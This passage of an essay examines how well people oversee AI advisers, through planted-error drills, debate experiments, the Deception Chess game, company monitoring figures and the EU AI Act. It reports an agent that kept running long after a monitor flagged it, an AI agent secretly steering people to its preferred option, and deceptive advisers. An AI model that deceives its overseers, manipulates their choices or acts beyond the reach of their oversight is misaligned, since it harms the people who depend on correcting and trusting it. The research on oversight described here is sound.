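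Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients. The AI has instructions to insert a small but important medical error in about one email in 1,000. If a doctor tries to send that email, the system blocks it and tells her what she missed. Investigators then check that the drill has harmed no patient, and they offer training to doctors who keep missing errors. Where a false answer could do harm before anyone could stop it, as in the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment.

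Suppose a company plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 7. The catch rate is 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 26 per cent. That range is wide, but it rules out a veto that stops half of such errors. If the adviser's real error rate is one in 1,000, the company would have to verify about 50,000 answers to learn as much from real mistakes. To narrow the margin to about 5 percentage points either way, it would need to plant about 185 errors.

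The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many mistakes nobody saw. If the reviewers caught 3 genuine errors in the same period, and genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 21 in all, of which 18 got through. Using the interval for the catch rate, the total ranges from about 12 to 43, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in how many genuine errors the reviewers caught.

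Airports have done this for years by projecting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Some of the projected images look unrealistic, and if screeners learn to recognise the fakes, the catch rate will overstate how many real weapons they would find.

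Planted errors might also make people more vigilant, because errors would no longer be rare. In the earlier bell-curve model, a botanist who faces one error in every 1,000 answers catches less than 1 per cent of the errors. If planted errors raised the rate to 20 in 1,000 and she adjusted her threshold to match, she would catch about 17 per cent of the real ones. She would also object to more right answers, about 16 in every 10,000.

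Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched screens of similar shapes for a letter T or O that was usually absent. In one experiment with 32 students, planting extra letters and pointing them out afterwards raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. False alarms didn't increase significantly, which is better than the bell-curve model predicts. Eye-tracking suggested that the students improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, not because they searched more of the screen.

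The method's main weakness is that planting one kind of error may not help people find other kinds. In another experiment, with 160 students, planting only one of the two letters did not help people find the other. A company that plants coding slips may get reviewers who are better at spotting coding slips but no better at noticing that an agent has solved the wrong problem.

Unlike the other designs, drills spoil the adviser's perfect record. The students in Jones and colleagues' study were far more likely to keep a correct objection after seeing the adviser fail than after seeing it succeed. But a reviewer who learns that her employer planted the failures may reasonably keep trusting the real adviser. Hunter and colleagues also worry that she could become too suspicious, or switch to an AI that her employer doesn't monitor. They propose a trial with at least 150 medical students to find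 out, but report no results.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for drills for the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. Apollo has planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. The closest is Anthropic's experiment in which most of the hired testers approved a dangerous command.

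A company can still use a drill to test its veto when the adviser is far better than its reviewers. If the reviewers caught almost none of the planted errors, the veto would be only formal. But the drill's designers can plant only errors they can think of, so reviewers could catch all of those and still miss the adviser's own mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that mistakes become harder to detect as AI improves, because its answers become more convincing.

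### Advisers that argue with each other

Someone who can't find the flaw in an answer may recognise it when a rival AI points it out. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally strong AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. When both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same record, so the judge can't decide by deferring to the one with the better record.

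Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using claims about ten little-known subjects in science and technology. One group chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a set-up known as *consultancy*, another group questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

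The result is encouraging, but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so random switching between answers would also have raised its accuracy towards 50. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Accuracy was highest when the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Weaker AI judges mostly didn't benefit from debate, and some did worse after it, so a company can't simply replace the human judge with a cheaper model.

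Earlier studies had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

*Confirmation bias* describes experiments in which AI judges became less accurate as the single consultant advising them became more capable, because they agreed with it more often. Debate seems to work better when there is a gap in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, though in all four the overseer succeeded less often as the system it was overseeing grew stronger.

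A user called Zane organised a small experiment with rival chess advisers on the internet forum LessWrong. *Deception Chess*, Zane's account of it, describes how a weak player named Alex faced a program that was probably stronger than he was. Three better players advised him in a group chat. One was honest and two wanted him to lose, but Alex didn't know which one was honest.

Alex won, but he thought it 70 per cent likely that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to give good advice, build trust and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that its position was lost before he got the chance. Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move that could have lost Alex the game. Aphyer thought the move was good but invented a worry that the queen would get trapped, which turned out to be correct.

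Alex succeeded without working out whom to trust. He concentrated on judging the moves instead, and said afterwards that recognising a good move was much easier than finding one. Recognising one is harder when the gap in skill between player and adviser is larger. In a second game, a newcomer to chess who was running out of time captured a rook on a deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder, and he lost the game. Zane organised only these two games, and the gaps in skill were far smaller than the gap between a person and a superhuman engine, so the games are best treated as illustrations.

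### Fewer and larger decisions

All these designs require people to judge many answers. An alternative is to give them fewer decisions and more time for each. In a 40-hour week, a person can spend about 14 seconds on each of 10,000 commands or two hours on each of 20 plans. Claude Code's users did reject far more plans than commands, though the figures don't show whether they rejected the right ones.

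Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions that only people may authorise. These could include starting a large training run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Automated monitors already do most of the routine checking. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, they flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50.

A limit set in advance, such as a rule that no adviser may operate the electricity company's switches, can survive a good record better than a veto over single answers, because people can enforce it without believing that a particular recommendation is wrong. The engineers could still persuade themselves to drop the rule after 10,000 right answers. To prevent that, the company would have to decide beforehand what evidence, other than the record, would justify lifting the limit.

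When a decision is reserved for people but AI agents prepare the options and write the recommendation, the people may only ratify it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting in 86 per cent of cases. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the large decisions too, and counting how many of them people reject. But a committee that makes 20 such decisions a year would spend most of its time on planted proposals if it had to review 50 of them, and with fewer, its catch rate would remain very uncertain.

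Human intervention can also come too late. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. If an emergency produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years.

Automated checks also have gaps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Using different reviewers clearly helps, although Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would probably also have added up. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. If an AI adviser left out an inconvenient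 fact, the omission might therefore go unnoticed by both people and automated checks.

Good automated checks can also leave people less able to take over. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays for staff practice only as far as practice seems worth its cost. Each hour of practice prevents fewer errors when the automated checker is good, so the organisation has good reason to pay for fewer hours. With the best checker, it catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 per cent with the weakest. But staff with the best checker get no routine practice, and when it first fails they catch 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for staff with the weakest. These figures come from an invented example, so only the direction of the effect matters.

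Some industries avoid this by making practice compulsory. Gan and Gan report that a licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The botanist's laboratory could have her diagnose 50 leaves a month without the program and compare her answers with the genetic tests. The laboratory would then learn whether she could still do the job when the program failed, even though the practice wouldn't make her better than the program.

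### What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes making overseers aware of automation bias. The 2021 proposal for the law, quoted by Hunter and colleagues, describes this bias as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

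These duties are based on the assumption that a trained person who knows about automation bias can catch the machine's mistakes. Much of the evidence suggests otherwise, including the experiments in which training didn't prevent automation bias. Noti and Chen cite many studies in which people were bad at judging when to override an algorithm, and conclude that designers should consider having the AI do the monitoring instead. Megalokonomou, who studied the Greek teachers, told Monash Business School that the standard reassurance about AI is "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work."

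A hospital could give a competent doctor full authority to reject a program's answers, warn her about automation bias, and still have an effective veto of 2.5 per cent. According to Gan and Gan, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without it.

Regulators could require evidence that oversight works, such as results from testing the person and the machine together before a hospital or agency starts using the system. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes such a test, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases with and without an AI's help. The AI's predictions strongly influenced how worried they were about each patient, sometimes improving their judgment and sometimes making it much worse.

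Another way to preserve the veto is to require planted errors in the AI's advice after the system is in use. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratory, or face sanctions. The rule would have to limit how much correct advice a reviewer rejects as well as set a minimum catch rate, because she could meet the minimum by rejecting everything.
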